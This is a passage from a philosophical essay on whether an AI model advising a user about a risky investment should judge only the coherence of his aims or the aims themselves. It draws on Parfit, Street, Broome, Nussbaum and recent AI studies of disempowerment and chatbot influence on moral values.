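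Derek Parfit thought that the Humean account fails even in the simple case of pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday arrives. His choice doesn't rest on any false belief. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

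The argument is that this man's preference is plainly unreasonable, because the name of a day is no reason to choose the worse pain, even though his preference involves no false beliefs or bad means. So some preferences are irrational because of what they are preferences for.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gave a more general argument that he called decisive. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument and sets it out in two premises and a conclusion:

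1. People have reasons now to avoid future agony.
2. Accounts that base all reasons on a person's own desires or concerns cannot explain this.
3. So those accounts are false.

To support the second premise, Parfit imagined someone who has thought carefully, knows all the relevant facts, and still has no desire to avoid some future period of agony. If avoiding the agony would serve none of this person's other present desires, a Humean apparently has to say that the person has no reason to avoid it.

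Sobel accepts the first premise and agrees that the conclusion follows from the two, but he denies the second. One way for a Humean to deny it is to point out that people in agony badly want it to stop, so the desire that supplies the reason may be one that the person will have later. But to explain why a desire that someone will have next week gives them a reason today, even if they don't care about it today, a Humean has to count future desires as well as present concerns. They then have to accept that people may have reasons they are indifferent to at the moment. On this version, Sam doesn't settle the matter by saying he no longer wants a house, because he may well want one again in five years.

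In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), the philosopher Richard Chappell finds Parfit's argument fairly persuasive but more ambitious than necessary, because it also counts against nihilists, who deny that anyone has a reason to do anything. He would rather attack the positive guidance in desire-based accounts, and asks what those accounts imply about a man wondering whether to torture a puppy.

### Quinn's radios and Scanlon's judgments

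Parfit's examples involve people who lack a desire they seem to have reason to have. Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), described the opposite case, a desire that seems to give no reason at all. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He has no further purpose in doing so, such as hearing music or news.

Quinn could not see how this state gave the man even a slight reason to turn on a radio within easy reach. It might explain why he did it, but would not make doing it sensible. If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, the case suggests that desires by themselves give no reasons. Quinn thought that for a desire to give a reason, the person must also see some good in what they are after.

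Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with his verdict but point out that he gives no argument for it, so they supply one. They hold that people have a reason to do something, in the sense that it makes sense given their information, only if they could rationally conclude by reflection alone that they have that reason. However long the man with the radios reflected, he would find nothing in favour of turning them on, and the bare fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count as a reason.

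But Smithies and Weiss think that the man lacks a real desire, because he feels no attraction to turning on radios. In their view, desires give reasons only insofar as they dispose people to have such feelings, so they do not conclude that reasons are independent of desires. If they are right, the case is evidence against one theory of what desires are, and much of the Humean account survives. Schroeder's treatment of the car suggests another reply, that the man does have a reason, but one so slight that it sounds false to mention it. That reply is harder to believe here, because the car at least contains iron, whereas nobody can name anything in favor of turning on the radio.

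Unlike Quinn's man, Sam presumably feels a strong attraction to being rich. Still, Quinn's case gives an assistant reason to ask what Sam finds good about wealth, even after he has said he wants it for its own sake. He might say freedom, respect, or the thrill of winning.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that ordinary desires rest on judgments or impressions about reasons, which can be wrong. When people want something, their attention is usually drawn to considerations that seem to count in its favour. A thirsty person has a dry throat, expects that drinking will feel good, and takes this as a reason to drink. Someone may keep thinking about the features of a new computer while judging that those features would be of no real use.

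Tanyi (2010), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, states a well-known argument that builds on this idea. Desires are based on reasons, which they pass on but cannot add to, so desires cannot themselves provide reasons for action. By this reasoning, if freedom is a good reason for Sam to want money, then freedom is the reason in favor of the venture, and his wanting the money adds nothing. If his reason for wanting the money is bad, the strength of his desire does not make up for that.

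Tastes are the hardest case for this argument. Someone who likes the taste of coffee usually has not judged that there is a reason to like it. Tanyi reports that Sobel uses such likes and dislikes as a counterexample to the claim that desires rest on reasons. Scanlon and Parfit reply that the reason to drink the coffee is the pleasure of drinking it, not the desire for it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) examines both accounts and concludes that nobody yet has a plausible alternative to desire-based explanations of such reasons.

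Many everyday requests for advice depend heavily on taste. If a user would rather live by the sea than in a city, it would be strange to look for a mistake. A defender of the substantive account can agree, because the claim that some ends are mistaken does not imply that every choice has one right answer.

### Street's reply and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street took up Parfit's example in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). On her view, what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values, together with the facts. She therefore has to address people whose values are bizarre but perfectly coherent.

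As Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she first distinguishes two interpretations of the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays. If he is indifferent only in advance, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, with the Monday self in effect plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. A Humean can attribute the sense that something has gone wrong to this conflict. But if he doesn't mind on Tuesdays either, it is no longer clear that he is in agony, and his choice looks much less foolish.

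Chappell thinks a third interpretation is needed, such as one in which a man hates the pain while it lasts but even then stands by the decision that led to it. He is suffering, but he has no inner conflict. Many people would still say he has made a mistake, and Street would have to deny it.

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, based on the Roman emperor known for his cruelty, is a more disturbing example. His single aim is to make others suffer as much as possible, he knows every relevant fact, and he has no conflicting values. Street accepts that if such a being existed, he would have most reason to torture people.

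She thinks this is tolerable for several reasons. Real torturers are almost never like this. They have attachments, fears and false beliefs, and their own values may well give them strong reasons to stop. A being with none of these would be more like an alien than a wicked man, and she expects that people who picture it in detail will be less inclined to think it is overlooking something. She also distinguishes moral reasons from a person's reasons overall, so one can call Caligula evil and his acts immoral without claiming that he has misunderstood his own situation. Her view doesn't imply that others should leave him alone, since their values give them excellent reasons to stop him.

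Street also challenges those who think there are truths about what matters that do not depend on anyone's values. If there were such truths, Caligula would be hopeless at recognising them, and so would a coherent person who cares only about counting blades of grass. Both would be just as sure of themselves as everyone else is. With so many coherent sets of values possible, she argues, we too would probably have missed the truth. Chappell, in *Moral lottery* (2011), replies that Street treats values like lottery tickets. We give every ticket the same chance because we know how a lottery works. Nothing comparable requires us to think that "only suffering matters" is as likely to be true as "suffering is bad".

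Supporters of the substantive account can also accept what Street says about aliens without accepting her conclusion. Caligula's strangeness explains why no argument would persuade him, but someone who can't be persuaded can still be wrong. Parfit's argument about agony similarly relies on the idea that a person's indifference to terrible pain does not make the pain matter less.

Neither side has a decisive argument. Street has to accept that a perfectly coherent torturer makes no mistake about his reasons, which many people find unbelievable. Her opponents have to explain how anyone could know which ends are mistaken, and Chappell's reply works only for people who already trust some of their judgments about value. The agony case seems to favour the substantive account, because the judgment that agony is bad is about as secure as any judgment about value can be, but the case is far from showing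 that Sam is wrong to want to be rich.

### From reasons to advice

The two accounts disagree less about real users than about imaginary ones. Sam almost certainly cares about many things he has not mentioned, such as his health, his friends and not being a burden to his family. A Humean can appeal to all of these, correct his arithmetic, ask him to picture failure in detail, and ask whether he will feel the same in five years. Some Humeans, who hold ideal-adviser theories, would go by what a better-informed Sam would want for himself.

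A Humean can criticise Sam's character too. Williams thought it sensible to tell people that they are cruel, selfish or imprudent, or that things would be nicer if they had different motives. He called it "bluff" only to claim that such people are irrational regardless of what they care about. He also thought we have reason to encourage people to be fair, partly because we care about fairness ourselves. His theory therefore allows us to try to change another person's ends, as long as we don't pretend that the person has made an error of reasoning.

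However, an adviser who believes that ends can be mistaken need not point out the mistakes. Owen Wingrave's relatives were confident that he had a reason to enlist, and Williams notes that even a defender of external reasons might well say they were wrong about him. The adviser may doubt their own ability to spot mistaken ends. They may think that Sam did not invite an opinion on his life when he asked about an investment. Or they may expect Sam to ignore the criticism, since telling people that an end is not worth having rarely works unless something they already care about supports the point.

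If Sam's end is mistaken, whether the assistant should tell him so still depends on what the assistant knows, what Sam has asked for and what speaking up would do. The view that no end can be mistaken doesn't by itself imply that the assistant should say nothing about Sam's ends. That conclusion also requires the premise that advice should only correct mistakes, which neither Hume nor Williams claimed.

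## The case for judging only coherence

Most arguments for the coherence-only view are about who should judge a person's ends, so they don't depend on Hume being right. Even someone who is sure Sam cares too much about wealth could accept them.

### Values that people must find for themselves

Sharma and colleagues wanted to measure how conversations with an assistant can disempower people. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions.

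Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell this person that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might get the facts right but pressure them, without their noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. The second case concerns the person's ends, and Sharma and colleagues would object just as much if the assistant had pushed the person towards protecting the forest, because even a push towards better values can leave the person with a judgment that isn't their own.

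They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, so an assistant using their definition need not treat Sam's sudden wish to be rich as one of his values. They hold that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgments with its own, however good its intentions. They liken their alternative to the approach of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy. A therapist in his tradition doesn't tell clients how to live, but helps them recover the ability to sense what matters to them and act on it. Rogers thought that clients who felt accepted and understood would tend to grow in healthy directions, but an assistant that copies his restraint in a ten-minute chat can't count on the same result.

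Judging only coherence looks worst when someone else has shaped the user's aims. Suppose a woman's partner has talked her, over several years, into wanting to give up her job and her friends. Her aims now fit together, so an assistant that checked only coherence would help her write the resignation letter. Sharma and colleagues can reply that aims must also be authentic, and that aims produced by manipulation are not. But they acknowledge that a transcript usually doesn't show what someone's authentic values are, and the woman would probably describe these aims as her own.

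Despair is a harder case for supporters of this view. A man might want to stop treatment for a curable illness because he sees nothing to live for. Without judging his ends, the assistant can correct him if he is wrong about his chances, ask whether he felt this way a year ago, and urge him to talk to someone he trusts. But if he has the facts right and has felt this way for years, an assistant that follows the view has nothing more to say to him. Supporters could make an exception for people in crisis, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the conversations they studied. But they would need to justify the exception. If the reason is that the man can't judge for himself at the moment, the exception is consistent with the view, because it rests on a claim about his capacities. If the reason is that his life is worth continuing whatever he thinks,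 the assistant is judging his end, which the view rules out.

### Self-government

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that people become capable of running their lives only by judging things for themselves, so it matters that Sam finds his own values even if an assistant could identify better ones. The essay is a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Liberal AI* (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that make up for people's missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose.

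The reply relies on John Stuart Mill, who compared the mental and moral powers to muscles that improve only with use. Someone who accepts a Choice Engine's recommendation of a car may get a better car than she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the options herself. If she does the same with every important decision for a decade, she can still opt out, but she may no longer be able to judge when she should. The essay calls getting what you want agency and deciding what to want autonomy, and argues that AI can increase agency while eroding autonomy. A Choice Engine must also decide which of a person's habits are biases and which are preferences. If it classed Sam's taste for long odds as a bias, it would set the standard for his choices while appearing only to help him meet it.

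Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did 48% better on practice work with ChatGPT's help, but 17% worse on exams taken without it. The study tested schoolwork, so it is not evidence about people's ability to judge what is worth wanting.

The argument is good against an assistant that decides for people or steers them without their noticing, but much weaker against one that tells Sam once, openly, that it thinks he is overrating wealth. Sam then has to work out whether he agrees, which exercises the faculties Mill wanted people to use. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill allowed others to reason with, persuade or entreat a man who was harming only himself, but not to compel him. An assistant that does all the work of checking whether Sam's choices are coherent might weaken his judgment more than one that argues with him.

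### Disagreement about the good

Thoughtful people who know the same facts disagree about how much a career matters compared with a family, and about how much risk belongs in a good life. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reasonable pluralism and thought a state should not use its power to promote one view of the good life.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public description of how its models should behave, applies a similar idea to AI. Models often work in areas where people disagree about what is moral, and according to OpenAI, greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make there. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the reply dwells on whether the user can justify the business ethically.

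Disagreement is a reason for modesty, but some ends are much more controversial than others. Many sensible people would defend Sam's wish to be rich. Hardly anyone would defend ruining one's health to impress strangers online, so an assistant that criticised that end would not be taking sides in a reasonable dispute. Rawls's principle was also meant for states, which can force people to comply. Friends and priests often take sides on disputed questions, and few people think this wrongs anyone. Like a friend, an assistant can't force Sam to do anything, but it advises far more people than any friend does.

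### One adviser for hundreds of millions

If a popular assistant overrates security, it pushes everyone who asks it for advice in the same direction, and few of them will be in a position to notice. Sam's uncle could mislead only one family with the same bias, and other families get advice from different relatives. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

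*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reviews several benchmarks and concludes that language models express structured value preferences, not neutral or random ones. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice on a moral dilemma influenced users' judgments whether or not it came with an argument, and concludes that chatbots give developers considerable power over those judgments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found lasting shifts in a particular direction, and warns of a loss of diversity in how people think.

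The fear that AI assistants will make people's values more alike may be overstated. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared three groups, each using a different commercial model, with a fourth group that used none. All four groups began with priorities that were, on average, more social than personal. In the three groups that used a model, the average priorities temporarily became more personal than social. Yet people's values and advice did not become detectably more alike, since people can all shift in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before.

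These findings support the worry about influence more than the proposed remedy. The last experiment used ordinary commercial models, so an assistant may well shift what people value even without a policy of judging their ends. Telling a billion people that their choices are "consistent with your values" also tells all of them that consistency is what matters. The scale argument seems to support assistants that offer several views and say which one is theirs at least as much as it supports assistants that offer none.

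### The developer's standing

Even an adviser with good judgment may lack the standing to comment on someone's ends. Sam's sister could tell him he has become obsessed with money, because she knows him and has to live with his reaction. He did not choose an AI company as a guide to life. He can't easily find out whose opinions shaped the model, and the company has a commercial interest in his coming back.

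OpenAI gives a version of this argument. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI says models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and prioritize those with higher authority. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

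This argument is about obedience and doesn't fully apply to opinions. A model that fills in Sam's investment forms and adds that it would keep the savings has done what he asked. Sam can also give an assistant some standing to offer its opinion by asking what it would do in his place.

OpenAI doesn't claim to be neutral either. It sets hard rules that users can't override, mainly against contributing to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking, and it says that deciding what "helpful and safe" means inherently involves value judgments. It reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, partly because more capable models need to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. So a developer can't avoid making moral judgments, but it can keep them few and publish them. The argument from standing supports this restraint, and it is most persuasive when the user has asked for help rather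 than an opinion.

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes in some detail how an adviser that respects people's values might work. The user supplies moral criteria, or answers questions about particular cases from which the software derives rules. The software then gathers the relevant facts, compares the options with the criteria, and recommends the one that fits best, perhaps ranking the rest. Someone who cares about animals could ask it for a restaurant that avoids meat from intensive farms. Its advice is always conditional, telling users what they ought to do if they hold those principles.

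Giubilini and Savulescu modelled this adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth used the observer's reactions to explain what moral statements mean, and its verdict is the same whoever asks. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser also calculates impartially, but each user sets the standard it applies.

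An adviser might tell Sam that if he wants to be rich more than anything else, and knows no better way to get there, he ought to invest. On the wide-scope reading, the adviser isn't telling him to invest, because Sam could also follow the advice by deciding to care less about being rich.

Asking people to be consistent can change them more than one might expect. If a user wants to be altruistic in a strictly utilitarian way, doing as much good as possible, an assistant that judges only coherence would often tell them to give away most of their income. They might respond by giving a third of it, or by concluding that they aren't utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a strength, since the user has revised either a principle or a judgment without being told which values to hold.

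The adviser would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath, so Giubilini and Savulescu add "moral filters", chosen with a panel of experts, that would stop it from advising people to kill or steal. They justify the filters on practical grounds, comparing them to the basic rules that liberal societies already enforce. They reject relativism and see starting from the user's principles as a first step. They hope that the adviser will help people towards more objective moral views and might eventually act as a persuader.

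Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, object that such an adviser helps only people who already have the right values. It doesn't push others to question theirs, and because people tend to think their own values superior, they may defer to advice that seems to follow from them. This objection underrates the utilitarian example, but it fits a user like Sam, who would probably welcome a recommendation to invest. Landes and colleagues prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which supplies facts, points out inconsistencies and biases, and keeps asking people for their reasons. An assistant could do all this without telling users that their ends are mistaken, so the coherence-only view allows quite demanding conversations.

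Another difficulty is that people change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued that some experiences transform what a person values. An assistant that holds users to their present values may discourage those experiences. Richard Pettigrew has argued that a rational choice should weigh the values of past, present and anticipated future selves, but a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the values a user will hold later. By Pettigrew's standard, an assistant that kept reminding Sam of his old goal of a house could be as much at fault as one that accepted his new goal without comment.

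In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose addressing the problem of change with a language model trained on a person's own writing and other data about them. It would infer their shifting values and help them reflect on who they want to become. In Sam's case, it might detect five years of careful saving. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an agent trying to infer someone's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto their behaviour. It also treats how to distinguish moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

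### "As judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers faced a similar problem before AI assistants existed. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended changes to how people encounter their options, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. The aim was to make people better off "as judged by themselves" rather than by whoever designs the choice.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The device offers a route that is supposed to be better than the driver's own, but the driver picks the destination, so it is paternalistic about means and not about ends. He sorts nudges into those that help people do what they already want, those that help with self-control, and those that create the preference by which people later judge the nudge.

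The test works well for the first two groups. Luke has heart disease, wants to take his medicine and is grateful for his doctor's reminders. Ted wishes he didn't smoke, and quits after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. Many people also say they have self-control problems. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had one, 70% said yes. An assistant that talked Sam out of rash investments would pass the test if he had asked it to on a calmer day.

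But Thomas, who is seriously ill, can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he will lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is content with his decision either way, so both ways of advising him pass the test. Sunstein accepts that the test can't show which is better, and that the doctor needs some view of what would be good for Thomas.

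Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, criticizes *Nudge* for switching between two interpretations of the test. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden also says that the doctor directs Thomas's attention but doesn't change his preferences.

Whichever description is right, an assistant will have trouble leaving Sam's ends alone. He may keep his money if it reminds him of the security he would lose, or invest if it mentions people who regret never having taken a chance, and he may be equally glad either way. The assistant can't mention everything he might care about, and what it selects reflects some idea of what matters. It can reduce this influence by asking Sam what he cares about before suggesting anything and by giving considerations on both sides, but it can't remove the influence, because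 even a list of both sides leaves something out. Supporters of the coherence-only view would do better to admit this and claim only that choosing what to mention leaves Sam more room to decide than a verdict on his ends would.

### Conflicts that are not mistakes

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives a different reason for leaving decisions to people. Truths about geography fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and anyone whose beliefs about the two cities conflict has made a mistake. Queloz follows philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams in thinking that truths about values largely don't fit together in this way. The demands of liberty and equality, or of truthfulness and happiness, can conflict even though both are genuine, with no common scale for weighing them.

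When values conflict like this, Queloz argues, the person who has to act must judge which matters more in the situation. He separates two questions in "What should I do?" An adviser might answer the first, which is what the relevant considerations favour, but nobody can answer for me the second, which is what I am going to do given those considerations. Even a model tuned to the user's own values, such as the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu describe, cannot answer that second question for the user. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every argument on each side and still have to find out which considerations are more important to them.

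This is perhaps the best philosophical support for an assistant's restraint, but it doesn't show that ends are beyond criticism. Queloz thinks a decision should be true to the person and responsive to impersonal reasons, and he welcomes AI that points out considerations people have missed. Sam would still have to decide for himself after hearing that he overrates wealth.

Queloz's argument also makes coherence a worse test. If values can conflict without error, a conflict among Sam's values isn't necessarily something for him to correct. He may be right to care about both a secure home and a chance at a larger life, and an assistant that urged him to make his values consistent could talk him out of something worth caring about. Consistency may also mean that he has stopped noticing one of the things at stake, so it doesn't show that he has understood his situation.

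Sam can't coherently intend both to invest the $40,000 and to put it toward the house, because he can't spend the same money twice. But he can invest it and still value the house, and if he later regrets giving the house up, that won't mean he was confused.

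## The case for judging ends

People who think assistants should judge ends start from a weakness in judging only coherence. If an assistant checks only whether a user's attitudes fit together, the user can answer nearly any objection by restating what they want. Almost every choice then passes, so telling users that their choices are coherent gives them very little help.

### How little coherence rules out

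Sam's venture has a 10% chance of returning $200,000, so on average he would get back $20,000, half of the $40,000 he would put in. If every dollar mattered equally to him, investing would be a mistake by his own standard.

Most people don't value every dollar equally, though, and economists don't require them to. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of coherent choice under risk, gives each outcome a number, called a utility, that is higher the more the person prefers it. To score a gamble, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose Sam gives 0 to losing everything, 8 to keeping his $40,000 and 100 to having $200,000. The venture then scores (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 0) = 10, more than the 8 for keeping his money. Investing is now the coherent choice, even though only Sam's account of how much he wants to be rich has changed, not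 the odds or the sums of money.

The 8 commits him to being equally happy with $40,000 or an 8% chance of $200,000. (If every dollar mattered equally to him, the figure would be 20.) An assistant could ask whether he would give up his savings for a 9% chance of $200,000. If he says no, his answers conflict, since a 9% chance scores 9. But he can remove the conflict by changing the 8 to 9.5, and the venture still scores higher.

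John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that people act as if they were maximising expected utility whenever their preferences satisfy a few conditions. One condition, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Someone who breaks this rule might pay for three swaps in a row and end up with what they had at the start. But the conditions restrict how preferences combine, not what people may prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many kinds of behaviour fit expected utility theory trivially, including that of an "agent" that does nothing.

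One objection to Sam's plan still seems to work. The roulette bet offers about a 16% chance of an even larger sum, so by his own figures it should score at least 16, above the venture's 10. Sam answers that he would rather back a business, which in effect splits "being rich" into being rich from a business and being rich from roulette. His choice is coherent again as long as he gives being rich from roulette a utility below about 62. Should the assistant let him make that split?

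### Maurice's holidays

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued that nobody can answer questions like this by checking consistency alone. He was arguing against moderate Humeans, who hold that people may prefer anything to anything as long as their preferences are consistent.

His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he picks mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Writing ≻ for "he prefers this to", his preferences run in a circle:

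> home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Yet Maurice doesn't seem confused. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the usual way of defending him, which is to describe his options in more detail. Staying at home after refusing mountaineering is cowardly, and staying at home after refusing Rome is not. If those are different outcomes, the circle disappears:

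> home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering refused)

The same defence works for everyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who wants only the best return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about particular pairs. He looks confused. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences are as consistent as Maurice's. Anyone can make any circular preferences consistent in this way, and transitivity then rules out nothing.

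Broome's remedy was to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice counts as such a difference, but the mere presence of Volkswagen among the options doesn't. Deciding which differences count requires a judgment about what is worth caring about, which a moderate Humean can't make. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean must either accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices or stop being a Humean.

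Dreier (1996), who finds the Humean view very attractive, looks for a way to defend it in *Rational Preference*. Maurice's redescribed preferences imply that he prefers "home (Rome refused)" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice in practice, because if he stays home when mountaineering is on offer, he is refusing mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine it, by asking whether he would rather be at home than on a mountain if there were nothing cowardly about staying home. If he wouldn't, his preferences really are circular. Consistency would then still rule something out, and nobody would have to decide whether cowardice matters. Filipović replies that Herb could also pass this test by adding the right imaginary preferences, which would make his actual choices no more sensible.

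Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks Broome's criticism is misdirected. Decision theorists start with a description meant to include everything the person cares about, and only then check for consistency. Maurice can say that cowardice matters to him or that it doesn't, but he can't switch between the two to escape criticism. Mamou would leave the choice of description to a separate theory. This may rescue decision theory, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because an assistant has to both settle the description and check for consistency. If it lets Sam decide which details matter, he will nearly always pass the consistency check, as Herb does.

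Broome's argument shows that a useful coherence test depends on some judgments about what is worth caring about, but those judgments may be very modest. An assistant can accept Sam's distinction between a business and a roulette wheel by assuming only that people can reasonably care how they make their money, which hardly anyone disputes. That assumption is much weaker than a judgment that he cares too much about being rich. Some conflicts also remain however the choices are described, such as a plan to spend the same $40,000 twice.

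### What an assistant is for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory can help people satisfy their preferences but offers no guidance on where those preferences should come from or which are acceptable. In their view, preferences rest on values and reasons, which people can examine and criticise. They therefore reject preferences as the alignment target and propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means behaving as a good assistant would.

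Supporters of judging ends think companies already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. These people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it suits them personally. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard, even though engineers call them preferences.

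On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. It respects those values and lets them change, but doesn't manipulate them. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger. But when a choice is hard because neither option is clearly better, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which is better.

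This makes the proposal less favourable to judging ends than it first appears. If Sam's choice between security and a chance of wealth is hard in this sense, the assistant shouldn't tell him which to value more. But it still has to decide whether the choice is hard. If Sam planned to invest money he had set aside for his daughter's operation, few people would say the options were too difficult to compare. An assistant can't distinguish that case from the original without some view of what makes money worth having.

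Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to judge ends more directly. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of giving machines fixed objectives. People can't state their objectives precisely enough, so a machine may do what they asked with terrible results, as happened to King Midas. Russell would have machines try to find out what people want, and remain unsure enough to keep asking. Wright and Sparks reply that people sometimes want pointless or bad things. They think a machine should work out for itself which ends are good, and that one which pursued pointless ends very efficiently wouldn't really be intelligent.

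This claim is about which ends a machine should adopt, so it bears more on whether the assistant should help Sam than on what it should say to him. A machine could judge his aim pointless without telling him. It could also judge ends well and still be wrong to act on its judgments without his agreement. But if the claim is right, the assistant has a reason to ask Sam why he wants to be rich even after he has stated his goal clearly, because his answer may reveal something good about wealth that the assistant has overlooked.

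Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Users could ask for a concierge that does what they say, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Developers would measure success partly by asking users days or weeks later whether they had regrets or had made progress towards their goals. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can stop the person from facing the situation honestly, and a rater who sees one reply at a time won't notice.

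The coach would judge ends less than its name suggests. It would explain its objections by citing the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it. If Sam said that his goal was to get rich, the coach could tell him the odds, but after that it would have no more objections to raise, just like the first assistant. Developers would make judgments about ends earlier, when they decided what to count as well-being. Anderson and colleagues use a broad conception, inspired partly by Aristotle and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which living well is more than feeling good.

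Regret is a doubtful measure of whether Sam chose well. Nine out of ten people who made his investment would lose everything, and many would regret it even if the gamble had suited their ends. The tenth would probably have no regrets, however foolish the choice was. Regret also doesn't identify people who have learned to expect very little.

### Adaptive preferences

A preference is adaptive when a person has come to want less because less was available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the fox's preference forms. It changes without his noticing, to spare him frustration. Someone who deliberately learns to want what they can have doesn't make the same mistake. If house prices had risen beyond Sam's reach and he had then come to believe that he never wanted a house, he would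 resemble the fox.

A supporter of the coherence-only view could accept all this, because Elster's test depends on how the preference arose, not on whether grapes are worth eating. Nussbaum argued in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that we must also consider what the person has given up. Adjusting to limits is often healthy, as when children stop wanting to fly like birds. But Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who didn't protest when the brick kiln in India where she worked paid women less than men for heavier work. To explain why only Jayamma's adjustment is a problem, Nussbaum relies on a list of things that everyone should be able to have or do, including good health and the chance to seek work on equal terms.

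Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers a more cautious test. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. Khader doesn't assume that people with such preferences are unable to think for themselves. A woman who gives in to her husband may be making the best of bad options, and outsiders should talk to her before deciding what she needs.

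Khader's test helps with the woman whose partner has talked her into wanting to give up her job and friends. Her aims are coherent and she calls them her own, but they seem to meet all of its conditions. An assistant using the test wouldn't have to discover her authentic values, but it would have to accept that friendship and some independence are part of a decent life, which is a judgment about ends. It would also need to know something about her relationship, which she might not mention if she only wanted help with a resignation letter. If she said that her partner disapproved of her friends, the assistant would have good reason to ask more.

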